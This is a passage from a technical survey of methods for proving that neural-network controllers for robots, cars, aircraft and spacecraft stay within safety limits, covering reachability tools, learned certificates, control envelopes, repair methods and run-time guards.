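All four tools proved the speed limit within about 3 s. The limit is linear. The margin is comfortable because the follower starts at about 30 m/s, while the smallest starting gap of 79 m would allow 49 m/s. The proof covers only this braking manoeuvre and ends after 5 s, when the car in front is still moving at about 23 m/s. Harder braking, or braking to a standstill, would need another proof.

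#### The quadrotor

The quadrotor has 12 states, six of which are uncertain at the start: three positions within ±0.4 m and three speeds within ±0.4 m/s. The controller has to bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m and keep it there.

CORA proved this in 33 s. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes on a server whose published specification lists no graphics processor. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges one hundredth as wide. Because six states are uncertain, its starting set had a trillionth of the original volume. The choice of set representation therefore matters far more here than for cruise control.

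#### Docking

No tool proved the docking speed limit from the full starting set, even though the benchmark looks easier than the quadrotor, with only four states and nearly linear spacecraft dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. CORA's developers report that its enclosure grew out of control even though the simulated runs looked stable.

The narrow margin probably also contributes, since the fastest start from the nearest corner is less than 2% below the limit. An octagon that lowers the permitted speed along the diagonal by 7.6% would exclude this start before the network issued a command.

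JuliaReach did prove that the speed limit holds when the range of starting velocities was halved, which also halved the fastest starting speed, to 0.198 m/s. Wang and colleagues had earlier proved it for 120 updates with a smaller network, and CORA and JuliaReach succeeded on the same task. The starting set in that task was only 2 m wide in each direction and contained a single velocity, 28% below the limit. Current tools can therefore handle the nonlinear limit when the starting set is small enough and its speeds are far enough below the limit.

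#### Training and the number of updates

The two navigation controllers have the same size and task but were trained differently. The robust one's training algorithm adjusted the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the robust controller safe 181 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it instead of 640. A designer who expects to need a proof can therefore greatly reduce the computation it requires by choosing this kind of training from the start.

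The cart and pole is the other unsolved benchmark. It has only four states, but its controller updates every 0.02 s, so a proof covering 10 s has to pass through the network 500 times. CORA completed the proof only with each starting range shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

#### Comparison with 2025

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware. A fifth tool, NNV, took part that year but not in 2026. The tools settled the same 21 instances in both years. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported only one additional proof since 2024, by CORA.

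Progress in 2026 was mostly in speed. After a rewrite of its Taylor-model software, JuliaReach took 14 minutes instead of 40 on the double pendulum, but it became slower on attitude control and navigation. There has been one new proof in two years, which suggests that progress on these benchmarks has nearly stalled, but few tools compete, and one that doesn't could do better.

### When the controller sees an uncertain state

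In the examples so far, the network receives the true state. If its measurements can be wrong by up to a known amount, a set-based tool can enlarge the set of possible states by that amount before bounding the network's command. The enclosure then grows a little at each update because every measurement can have a new error.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backwards from the horizon instead of forwards from the start. For every state, it computes the smallest safety margin that the machine will have before the horizon if all errors and disturbances turn out as badly as possible. For the robot, the margin is 10 m/s minus the speed. In discrete steps, the rule is

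V(state, now) = the smaller of the margin now and the lowest V(next state, next update)

where "lowest" means over all permitted errors and disturbances. At the horizon V equals the margin. A state with a positive V is safe until then, and the remaining states are those from which failure is possible.

Suppose the robot's speedometer may be wrong by 0.2 m/s in either direction, so in the worst case the speed approaches 10.2 m/s. Working backwards shows that any starting speed up to 9.62 m/s is safe for 1 s, but only starting speeds up to 8.55 m/s are safe for 2 s. A robot that starts at 8 m/s passes the 2 s proof but can break the limit after 2.3 s.

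In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply this method to controllers that rely on cameras. They assume that the camera and its image-processing software add a bounded error to the true state before it reaches the controller. If the controller is a simple formula, they can find the worst error exactly. If it is a neural network, they use α,β-CROWN to bound its commands and assume the worst command within the bounds.

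Their first example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 s. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a formula turns the estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the estimation errors on simulated images. They could prove safety for error bounds covering up to 99.68% of the errors. When they raised the coverage to 99.7%, the original steering formula was no longer safe, but the calculation gave other settings that were.

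The second example is a lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse in the dark, by 0.1 m per second in each direction. Its controller is a network trained to imitate a model-predictive controller. From the results, Lin and colleagues derived a schedule that switches on the headlights only when the rover needs them to stay safe. They also ran 10,000 random simulations of the original controller from every point on the grid, but these missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation found.

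In a simpler rover task, NNV computed a set of possibly unsafe states that was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as Lin and colleagues' set, and the ratio rose with the horizon. But NNV replaced its set with a box after every step, which discards the links between states, so the result doesn't show that Hamilton-Jacobi methods are tighter than polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models.

The main drawback is the grid. The rover's grid covers three states and time, with 100 values for each, so it has 100 million points. Bounding the network's commands over this grid took about 30 minutes. A grid with 100 values for each of the quadrotor's 12 states would have 10²⁴ points, far too many to store. Values between grid points are also only approximate, and a strict proof has to account for that error.

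### The size of problem within reach

The quadrotor, with 12 states, is the largest plant for which an ARCH-COMP tool proved a property in 2026. The proof covered 50 updates and a network with 192 hidden units. The unicycle's controller has 500 hidden units, but the unicycle's starting position may vary by only 5 cm in each direction. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Tools can check far larger networks in isolation, so the repeated passage through network and plant limits closed-loop proofs more than network size does.

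The tools can still fail when the starting set is of practical size, as in the docking benchmark, or when the time horizon is long. A ten-minute delivery with an update every 0.1 s has 6,000 updates, 12 times as many as the cart and pole. Computing enclosures one update at a time is unlikely to work over that many updates unless the enclosures stop growing, so a proof for a whole delivery usually needs a method without a time horizon.

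Camera input is the hardest to handle. Verifying a closed loop that includes a camera requires a model of which images can occur in each state, and nobody has an exact one for a real street or runway. The taxiing benchmark from VNN-COMP uses an image-generating network instead, so it covers only the images that network can produce.

Lin and colleagues use an error bound instead of modelling the images, but someone has to justify that bound for every image in the operating domain. A test set can't prove that errors never exceed a bound, because it only shows how often they do. Even in the simulator, about 3 errors in 1,000 exceeded the largest bound for which the original taxiing controller was provably safe. If fog or a dirty lens causes errors larger than the bound on a real runway, the proof no longer applies.

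## Proving the speed limit for unlimited time

In an eight-hour shift, the delivery robot's controller updates 288,000 times, and a proof over 20 s covers only the first 200 updates. An engineer can't apply the same proof to the next 20 s because it assumes a starting speed between 0 and 7 m/s, and by then the robot is moving at almost exactly 10 m/s.

The engineer could repeat the proof without limit if every run ended inside the set it started from. An invariant set is one where every update that starts inside the set also ends inside it. For the robot, the speeds from 0 to 10 m/s form such a set. The one-step check has already shown that no speed in this range leads to a next speed above 10 m/s, and none leads to a speed below zero because the network never brakes at these speeds.

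The same argument applies to every later update. The speed can't leave the set between updates either, since it changes at a constant rate. The limit therefore holds forever in the model.

### Wind and sensor errors

Suppose the wind can change the robot's acceleration by up to w, and the speedometer can be wrong by up to e. The worst case is a tailwind combined with a reading that is too low, because the controller then commands too much acceleration. Without either, the next speed is at most 0.9v + 1. With both, it is at most

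0.9v + 1 + 0.1(w + e)

A cap c holds for ever if a robot travelling at c or less can't exceed c at the next update. This requires

0.9c + 1 + 0.1(w + e) ≤ c

which simplifies to c ≥ 10 + w + e.

| Disturbance | Lowest limit that holds for ever |
|---|---|
| None | 10 m/s |
| Wind worth up to 0.5 m/s² | 10.5 m/s |
| Speedometer error of up to 0.3 m/s | 10.3 m/s |
| Both | 10.8 m/s |

A better analysis could not lower these figures, because a steady tailwind and a steady speedometer error together bring the speed arbitrarily close to 10.8 m/s. To restore the limit of 10 m/s, the designer has to change the controller. Replacing the constant 7 with 6.2 is enough, but the robot then levels off at 9.2 m/s in calm weather. A controller that reacts twice as strongly to excess speed would halve the effect of the wind, but the speedometer error would still add 0.3 m/s.

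The guarantee also holds only while its assumptions hold. If the speedometer sticks at 5 m/s, its error soon exceeds any reasonable bound, and the controller keeps commanding 3 m/s² whatever the actual speed.

### Barrier certificates

A simple range is rarely invariant once position matters, because it includes states in which a crash is already unavoidable. A barrier certificate describes a better set by means of a function h, with h ≥ 0 for the states in the set. In continuous time, Li and colleagues require that wherever h ≥ 0,

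rate of change of h ≥ -αh

for some positive constant α. The machine may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not move outwards at all.

For a robot that can brake at 4 m/s², a suitable function is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, h = d - v²/8. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 8 m/s, h is 12 m when the robot is 20 m from the wall, and the condition allows it to accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 12 m from the wall it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 8 m it must brake fully.

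The condition for a *control barrier function* is weaker. In every safe state, at least one available command must satisfy the inequality. The network might not choose such a command, so engineers use these functions mainly in run-time guards.

### Lyapunov certificates

A Lyapunov function V also shows that the machine settles. At every update, this energy-like quantity must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ:

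V(next state) ≤ (1 - κ) × V(state)

For the delivery robot, V can be the difference between its speed and 10 m/s. This difference shrinks by 3% in the first update from a standstill and by 10% per update above 7 m/s. For any level ρ, if V shrinks throughout the set of states where V is below ρ, that set is invariant, because V can't rise to ρ from inside it.

Li and colleagues include a theorem that generalises the wind calculation to other disturbances. If V starts at or below ρ and a disturbance can add at most ν to V per update, then V stays at or below ρ as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. For the robot near 10 m/s, κ is 0.1 and the wind adds at most 0.05 m/s per update, so ν/κ is 0.5 m/s, the same margin as before. With many states, nobody can work this out by hand, but a verifier can check the theorem's conditions.

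α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but the set where V < ρ usually has a curved boundary. Li and colleagues therefore use the verifier to prove that, for every state in a box surrounding the set, either V ≥ ρ or the next state lies in the box and V has shrunk enough. Requiring V to shrink throughout the box would often reject a valid certificate, because V may not shrink in the corners, which lie outside the set.

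### Training a certificate

For most machines nobody knows a formula for h or V, so researchers train a second network to approximate the function. The training program samples states and penalises the network wherever it violates a condition. When the penalty reaches zero on every sample, a verifier searches the continuous space between them. If it finds a counterexample, the program adds that state and some nearby states to the training data and trains again. This repeats until the verifier proves that no counterexample exists. Many versions adjust the controller along with the certificate.

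In *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang uses a verifier based on bounds and adds training data from every region it fails to prove. Some of these regions contain no real violation and fail only because the bounds are loose, but training there can still make the certificate easier to prove.

A certificate can also be valid but nearly useless, because the conditions are easiest to meet if the network places almost every state outside its safe set. Wang therefore designed the training objective to push the safe set towards the largest possible one.

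### The docking proof

Mandal and colleagues applied this loop to the docking spacecraft in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. They wanted to prove that the deputy always docks and never exceeds its distance-dependent speed limit on the way.

Ordinary training had not guaranteed that a controller would stay within the speed limit. Controllers of several sizes were trained by reinforcement learning, and each was simulated on 4,000 random approaches. A network with two layers of 32 units docked every time but stayed within the limit in only 5% of runs. With 64 units per layer, the network stayed within it in every run, and with 200 units per layer, in 92%. Larger networks were therefore not consistently safer, and even 4,000 runs without a violation do not prove that a controller will always stay within the limit.

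Simpler proofs also failed. In one, the team looked for a quantity, such as the distance to the chief, that always improves within a few updates. The verifier kept finding counterexamples where the deputy was already close to the chief along one axis and had to manoeuvre. In another, they divided the states into cells and recorded which cells could lead to which. The recorded transitions formed endless loops between cells even when no real trajectory loops.

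Their certificate is a function V with three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the docking region with V ≤ 1, V falls by at least 0.0000001 by the next update.

A deputy that starts with V ≤ 1 can therefore never enter an unsafe state. V also has a minimum, so it can't fall forever, and the deputy must eventually dock. If the minimum is -10, the value the team assigned to the docking region, the conditions allow docking to take 110 million updates. Most of the simulated controllers docked in 50 to 60 updates.

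The controller has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and the certificate has two of 30. Even with networks this small, the loop produced a verified pair in only one of 25 attempts, with a limit of 12 hours each. Two changes made the task manageable. First, the team fixed V in advance for the docking region and the unsafe states, so the network had to learn V only for the states in between. Second, they chained several pairs together. The first pair's controller takes the deputy to the docking point, and each later controller brings it into the region covered by the previous pair.

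| Starting square | Pairs in the chain | Successful runs of the last stage | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.2 to 2.3 h |
| ±3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 to 2.7 h |
| ±4 m | 1 | 0 of 5 | – |
| ±4 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.6 to 1.9 h |
| ±11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 to 9.1 h |

The last row is the main result. The deputy docks without breaking the speed limit when it starts at rest anywhere in a square extending 11 m from the chief in each direction. The average computing time was 7.7 hours. These totals include only the fastest of five runs for each earlier stage, so the full computing time was considerably longer.

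To get this far, Mandal and colleagues simplified the original benchmark in several ways besides bringing the deputy closer:

- They reduced the hidden layers from 256 units to 20 and replaced smooth activation functions with ReLUs.
- They removed two of the controller's inputs, the current speed and the current speed limit, because both are nonlinear functions of the state.
- They changed the reward to measure distance along the two axes instead of in a straight line, which made the controller's behaviour easier to verify. A further reward term for distance was meant to bring the deputy close to the goal and discourage spiral approaches.
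- They replaced the circular docking region, 1 m across, with a 0.7 m square inside it.

The proof is also in discrete time, so it doesn't cover the speed between updates. Its most important restriction is the region it covers, where the limit varies only between 0.20 and about 0.23 m/s. The proof therefore hardly tests the part of the limit that depends on distance. At the benchmark's original 150 m, the limit would be 0.51 m/s.

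Flying this controller would also require carrying the certificates on board, because the software uses them to decide when to switch from one controller to the next. The proof establishes a drop in V only about as large as the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so rounding could cancel it. Training aimed for a drop 1,000 times as large.

### Borrowing a proof from control theory

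For many machines, control engineers have already proved which commands are safe in which states. A rule of this kind is a *control envelope*, and it usually leaves a choice. For the delivery robot, the envelope could permit any acceleration u with

v + 0.1u ≤ 10

A controller that stays inside this envelope keeps the robot within its speed limit forever, whatever else it does. An engineer can therefore certify a network by showing that its command satisfies the rule at every speed up to 10 m/s. The robot's network passes this check. The check also locates the fault in the version with the weight of 0.5, which leaves the envelope above 9.84 m/s.

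Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that mix software decisions with continuous motion. The method has four steps:

1. An engineer writes the envelope and the plant in this logic and proves them safe for unlimited time with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof produces an invariant set.
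2. A program derives a formula that states, for any state and command, whether the envelope permits the command.
3. A neural network verifier checks that the network's command satisfies the formula at every state in the invariant set.
4. If the check succeeds, a theorem carries the envelope's guarantee over to the network.

The verifier doesn't have to track the machine's motion over time, because the first step already accounts for the physics. No enclosure grows from one update to the next, and the length of the journey doesn't affect the proof.

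The formula is hard to verify because it typically contains squares and products, as in a braking distance, and many combinations of "and" and "or", while most verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed layout. Mosaic, the second part of the work, converts the formula into a form these verifiers accept. It bounds the nonlinear conditions with linear ones and divides the input space into regions, so that the verifier analyses each region only once. For the aircraft example below, a naive translation could produce up to 39 trillion separate queries, but Mosaic produced about 19,000.

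Straight-line approximations can cause false alarms, so Mosaic checks every apparent counterexample exactly. These checks are practical because a ReLU network is a single linear function in a small enough region around the counterexample. The exact solver therefore handles only the network's few inputs, not its hidden units. Combining the approximations with exact checks makes the method sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.

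#### Cruise control and aircraft

In the cruise-control example, a car approaches another from behind and must never hit it. Depending on the network and the approximation, the tool took between 47 and 300 s to prove a controller safe or list all its unsafe regions. These proofs cover a journey of any length, while those from ARCH-COMP cover five seconds of driving. However, they assume that the car in front never changes speed, whereas in ARCH-COMP it brakes.

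The aircraft example is a vertical version of the ACAS Xu problem. Its networks, each with 270 ReLUs, advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the system chooses a network based on its previous advice. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of the networks against an envelope from earlier work. The check covered intruders in level flight, from 6 to 40 s before the aircraft would meet.

The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed. For these, the tool took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to map every unsafe region, and found 5,259 to 49,428 per network. In one case, the network used after an order to climb outputs an order to descend, and a near-collision follows 6 s later.

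Proving two of the eight networks safe doesn't prove the whole system safe, because each network's advice determines which network is used next. When the team allowed intruders to climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for those two. They also left out the advisory "clear of conflict", as the earlier work had done.

In a third example, a network steering an airship in gusty wind performed very well on average but was unsafe over large parts of its input range. The problem appeared only in unlikely gusts, and the team found it only through verification.

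### Imperfect brakes and rounded numbers

VerSAILLE's guarantee assumes exact measurements, exact commands and exact arithmetic. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) showed that some envelopes give no guarantee of safety without these assumptions. Its simplest example is a robot that can only drive towards a wall. In each control cycle, the robot may choose any speed that doesn't take it past the wall, which is safe for ever if it moves at exactly that speed. But if its true speed can exceed the chosen one by even a tiny amount, a robot standing at the wall can hit it. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the error can move the robot forwards in every cycle. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem.

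The proof treats the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent. The controller picks a command from the envelope, and the opponent then picks the errors, up to stated bounds. An envelope is *robust* if the controller always has a command that remains safe whatever the opponent does. The engineer checks for robustness first, because no network can pass if the envelope isn't robust. The verifier must then show that the network's command stays within the envelope for every permitted error.

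The envelope from the first cruise-control study was not robust because it assumed the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate, which no real brake does. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved it safe again and verified a network with 256 ReLUs for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact commands. The two aircraft networks that had passed earlier also passed with small errors, in 19 and 27 minutes.

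The same error bound can guide the conversion to on-board code. Small computers often use *fixed-point* numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. The program Daisy selects the number of digits for each variable so that the rounding error stays within the bound. For a corridor robot that could tolerate speed errors of 0.25 m/s, Daisy cut the numbers from 32 bits to at most 17, which reduced the calculation from 68 machine cycles to 30. The savings were much smaller for the larger networks, and the aircraft networks needed about 42 bits.

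An engineer has to divide such a bound between rounding errors and actuator errors, because both change the command. If rounding in the code uses the whole allowance, there is no room for actuator errors such as those caused by worn brakes.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | What the engineer supplies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant set found by hand | The set and a plant model | Nobody can guess a suitable set for a complicated machine |
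| Learned certificate | Starting, goal and unsafe sets, a plant model, and a way to train the controller | Training runs out of time without showing whether the controller is unsafe |
| Control envelope | A plant model and an envelope with a proof | The network leaves the envelope, or the envelope is not robust |

Learned certificates require less expertise than envelopes, but their failures are hard to interpret. When the docking loop timed out, the cause could have been an unsafe controller, a certificate network that was too small or too little time. An envelope requires someone who can write a proof in differential dynamic logic, unless a published proof fits the machine, but a failed check gives the engineer a specific state and command to examine. That command may be harmless, since an envelope can be stricter than safety requires.

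Recent work has mainly made learned certificates easier to check. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer noted that earlier researchers had formally verified such certificates in continuous time only for simple linear controllers. The continuous-time conditions are harder to check because they involve the slope of V as well as its value. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN handles the slope by adding its calculation to the network as extra operations and bounding the result in the usual way.

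The tutorial also covers *contraction*, a condition under which any two trajectories get closer together. The delivery robot meets this condition above 7 m/s, where speeds of 8 and 9 m/s become 8.2 and 9.1 m/s, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.9 m/s. It doesn't meet the condition below 7 m/s, because the gap stays the same. Li and colleagues' version of contraction doesn't require the closed loop to be smooth, so it suits ReLU controllers.

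The examples remain small. The tutorial's worked example in continuous time has two states, and the simulated quadrotor whose stability properties α,β-CROWN settled in VNN-COMP has six. For envelopes, the largest networks that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer report are the aircraft networks, with 270 ReLUs. They see the shortage of learned controllers that are actually safe for unlimited time, rather than network size, as the main obstacle to further case studies.

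## What to do when the proof fails

If a failed proof is a false alarm, only the proof needs more work. If the violation is real, an engineer has to change the controller or guard it.

### Real violations and false alarms

The delivery robot has a correct controller and a faulty one, in which training produced a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. For starting speeds from 7 to 8 m/s, plain intervals can't prove either controller safe, and the two failures look alike. The enclosure passes 10 m/s at update 9 for the correct controller and at update 8 for the faulty one. In a simulation starting at 8 m/s, the robot's speed approaches 10 m/s without reaching it under the correct controller, but passes 10 m/s at update 10 under the faulty one. The alarm about the correct controller was false, and a zonotope enclosure removes it.

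*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to larger systems. The procedure divides the starting set into cells and, for each cell,

1. simulates many sampled starting states;
2. repeats any run that enters the unsafe set in higher-precision arithmetic, in case rounding caused the violation;
3. encloses the reachable states and tightens the enclosure by adjusting the lines that bound each ReLU;
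4. refines the analysis where the answer is still open, including by working backwards from the unsafe set.

Simulated crashes can be false too. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), one crash disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) checks every counterexample from its neural network search by replaying it in the actual system model. If the replayed run avoids the unsafe states, the program excludes that counterexample and searches again.

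If a real violation also occurs under full braking, the engineer has to correct the starting set rather than the controller. If no simulation breaks the limit and no tighter enclosure proves the states safe, their safety remains unknown and the engineer must treat them as unsafe.

### Retraining

Retraining with the failing states added to the training data can correct the commands in those states, but it also changes commands in others, because a network uses the same weights for many states. Suppose the verifier finds that the faulty delivery robot breaks its limit when starting from 9.9 m/s. Training could fix this by lowering the constant 3 in the controller to 2.45, but the robot would then accelerate more slowly at every speed and would still break the limit when starting from 10 m/s. In a larger network, the correction could also create violations in states that were safe before.

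The KeYmaera X study retrained a car controller to pass verification. Other cars braked hard at random during training, and 80% of the training runs began in states from which the car could stay safe. The team also shrank the network to two layers of 16 units. Verification took 1.9 hours and still found 11,059 regions with counterexamples.

Stricter training can also stop a machine from doing its job. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which each safety violation may cut off all future reward. They applied it to docking, where the speed limit drops to 0.05 m/s within half a metre of the goal. The network learned to hover just outside the goal, where it could collect nearly all the reward without risking a violation. In simulations of a small satellite, it entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. Adding a separate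 reward for being at the goal, one that violations didn't cut off, raised completion to 79.4%, while compliance with the safety limits fell from 97.1% to 94.5%.

### Changing single actions with ReachECO

Local repair changes only the commands that cause trouble. The difficulty is finding them, because the harmful command may come well before the violation.

Suppose a robot updates its command once a second, brakes at up to 4 m/s², and is travelling at 8 m/s, 12 m from a wall. Its controller coasts for one second and then brakes fully. After the first second, the wall is 4 m away and the robot needs 8 m to stop, so changing the second command can't prevent a crash. Changing the first command to full braking would stop the robot 4 m short of the wall.

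In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues published ReachECO, a program that automates this reasoning. It runs reachability analysis forwards until an enclosure touches an unsafe state, then looks for other actions that would avoid the violation. If it finds none, it goes back one update and looks for an action there, now checking one more step into the future. It records states from which it has shown a crash is unavoidable, called *losing* states, so that it doesn't search them again. After changing the controller, it repeats the forward analysis from the earliest update that the change could affect.

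The method needs a controller that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and gives one action in each. The verifier can then use the exact command for a whole cell instead of bounding a network's output. A repair replaces the action in some cells and leaves the others unchanged. Several repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller.

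Kresse and colleagues use a type of network that can be trained by gradient descent and then converted exactly into a digital circuit with such cells. They prove that any controller ReachECO returns as repaired is safe in the model, and that the search always ends, though it may end with "unknown". If ReachECO tries every action, it finds a repair whenever its enclosures can verify one. This is too slow when there are many possible actions, so the experiments use a short list, and in some cases only full braking.

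#### Results on three tasks

In the cruise-control task, a car must not hit another car that travels at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. The starting set covered about 96% of the states from which braking could still prevent a collision. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

The table compares ReachECO with other repair methods. Some of them work only if the losing states are known in advance, which is possible for this simple task but rarely for harder ones.

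| Method | Losing states known? | Average time | Actions changed | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | Yes |
| Retraining a controller with cells | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | Yes |
| Retraining a ReLU network | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | Yes |
| Adding a local patch to a ReLU network | Yes | 88 s | 1.2% | Verifier couldn't check it |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | 19 s | 12.6% | Yes |
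| Retraining a ReLU network with STLGym | No | 47 s | 41.4% | No |

Retraining can therefore succeed when a verifier supplies the failing regions and checks each new version, but it changes much more of the controller. STLGym, which had no verifier, produced no controller that was safe in every simulation. The ReLU patch changed the least, partly because that network was safer to begin with.

In the docking task, ReachECO proved three controllers safe all the way to docking, which took more than 850 updates. One controller needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. Before any changes, the third was safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than a thousandth of one percent. Each controller took 15 to 65 minutes. No ARCH-COMP tool had proved the speed limit from that benchmark's full starting set, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger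 set. But the ARCH-COMP tools had to verify a given network with smooth activation functions, while Kresse and colleagues trained controllers to suit their method.

The third task was to steer a car around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash, but the enclosure touched an obstacle after three updates. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the new controller passed. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the original controller had rare failures there or the enclosure was too loose. When a repair is this small, an engineer may prefer to make it without finding out which explanation is right.

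All three tasks have few states. Searching many updates back takes a lot of computation, and the enclosures were designed for each benchmark. An engineer with a conventional network would first have to train a controller of the right type.

### Storing the known errors in a Safety Net

A Safety Net leaves the network unchanged and stores the correct answers for the inputs it gets wrong in a table. At run time, the program looks in the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. This requires knowing the correct answer for every input, which is possible when the network compresses an existing table.

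Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The logic for the full systems needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. The team trained the networks, compared their advice with the original logic's at every grid point, and stored each disagreement.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
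|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the original | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks agree with the original at at least 97% of the points, and the table corrects the rest. Compared with 4 GiB, the horizontal system is about 860 times smaller and the vertical one about 18 times smaller.

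This comparison is too favourable, because the simplified systems cover far fewer situations than the full ones. The horizontal system, for instance, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact error table would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Full systems have up to 10,000 times as many states, so compression would matter more for them, but nobody has shown how large their error tables would be.

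The guarantee also holds only at grid points. A network can give the right command at 9 and 10 m/s and still command 3 m/s² at 9.8 m/s, which would take the delivery robot past its limit. Christensen and colleagues avoid this by rounding every state to the nearest grid point before looking up the advice, but the system then acts on a slightly wrong state. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings for a full circle, about one every 9°, so the bearing can be off by 4° or more. Near the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right", that could change the advice.

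Agreement over continuous regions is a stronger result. According to Christensen and colleagues, the 2021 study that introduced Safety Nets divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network's advice throughout each box. Any box that failed went into the table. The best networks agreed on only 95.4% and 95.8% of the boxes, but that agreement holds for every state in those boxes. The study covered only fixed speeds and aircraft already at their closest point.

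With either method, the Safety Net is only as safe as the original table. It also can't repair a controller trained by reinforcement learning for a task with no such table.

### Run-time guards

A guard leaves the network unchanged and corrects its commands during operation. For the delivery robot, the next speed is at most v + 0.1(u + w), where w is the strongest acceleration the wind can add. Keeping this at or below 10 m/s requires

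u ≤ (10 - v)/0.1 - w

The guard forwards the network's command if it is below this cap and otherwise sends the cap. The table shows the guard's effect on the faulty controller, with a wind allowance of 0.5 m/s².

| Speed | Network's command | Cap | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 9.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 9.7 m/s | 1.65 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.65 m/s² |
| 9.8 m/s | 1.6 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
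| 9.9 m/s | 1.55 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 10.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | -0.5 m/s² | -0.5 m/s² |

The robot now stays within its limit whatever the network commands, if it starts at 10 m/s or less and can brake as required. In calm air it settles at 9.95 m/s. Redesigning the correct controller to allow for the same wind would make the robot settle at 9.5 m/s, because that controller slows it gradually while the guard acts only near the limit.

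#### Switching to a backup controller

A cap on one command isn't enough when position matters, because the machine must also still be able to stop. A *simplex* guard contains a backup controller, such as full braking, and checks whether the backup would still work after the network's next command. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose the robot is travelling at 6 m/s, 5 m from a wall, and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 4.5 m to stop. Coasting for another 0.1 s would leave only 4.4 m, so the guard rejects the command to coast and brakes instead. The robot stops 0.5 m from the wall.

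*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the general construction. The guard simulates the backup over a fixed number of steps and accepts a command only if the resulting state is *recoverable*. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, avoids failure and brings the machine to a set of states where the backup can keep it safe from then on. For the robot, standing still clear of the wall is such a state. Hamilton and colleagues call a guard implicit if it simulates the backup and explicit if it uses a set worked out in advance. An explicit guard usually runs faster, but someone has to find the set.

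*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods that rely on a backup controller. One of them, gatekeeper, tests several possible times for switching to the backup instead of using a fixed one, so the network can often stay in control longer. This advantage nearly disappears if gatekeeper's horizon is too short or the times it tests are too far apart. All three methods depend on an accurate model and a good backup. With a poor backup, fewer states are recoverable.

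#### Barrier-function filters

A filter based on a control barrier function changes the network's command only as much as needed to satisfy the barrier condition. It does this by solving a small optimisation problem at every update.

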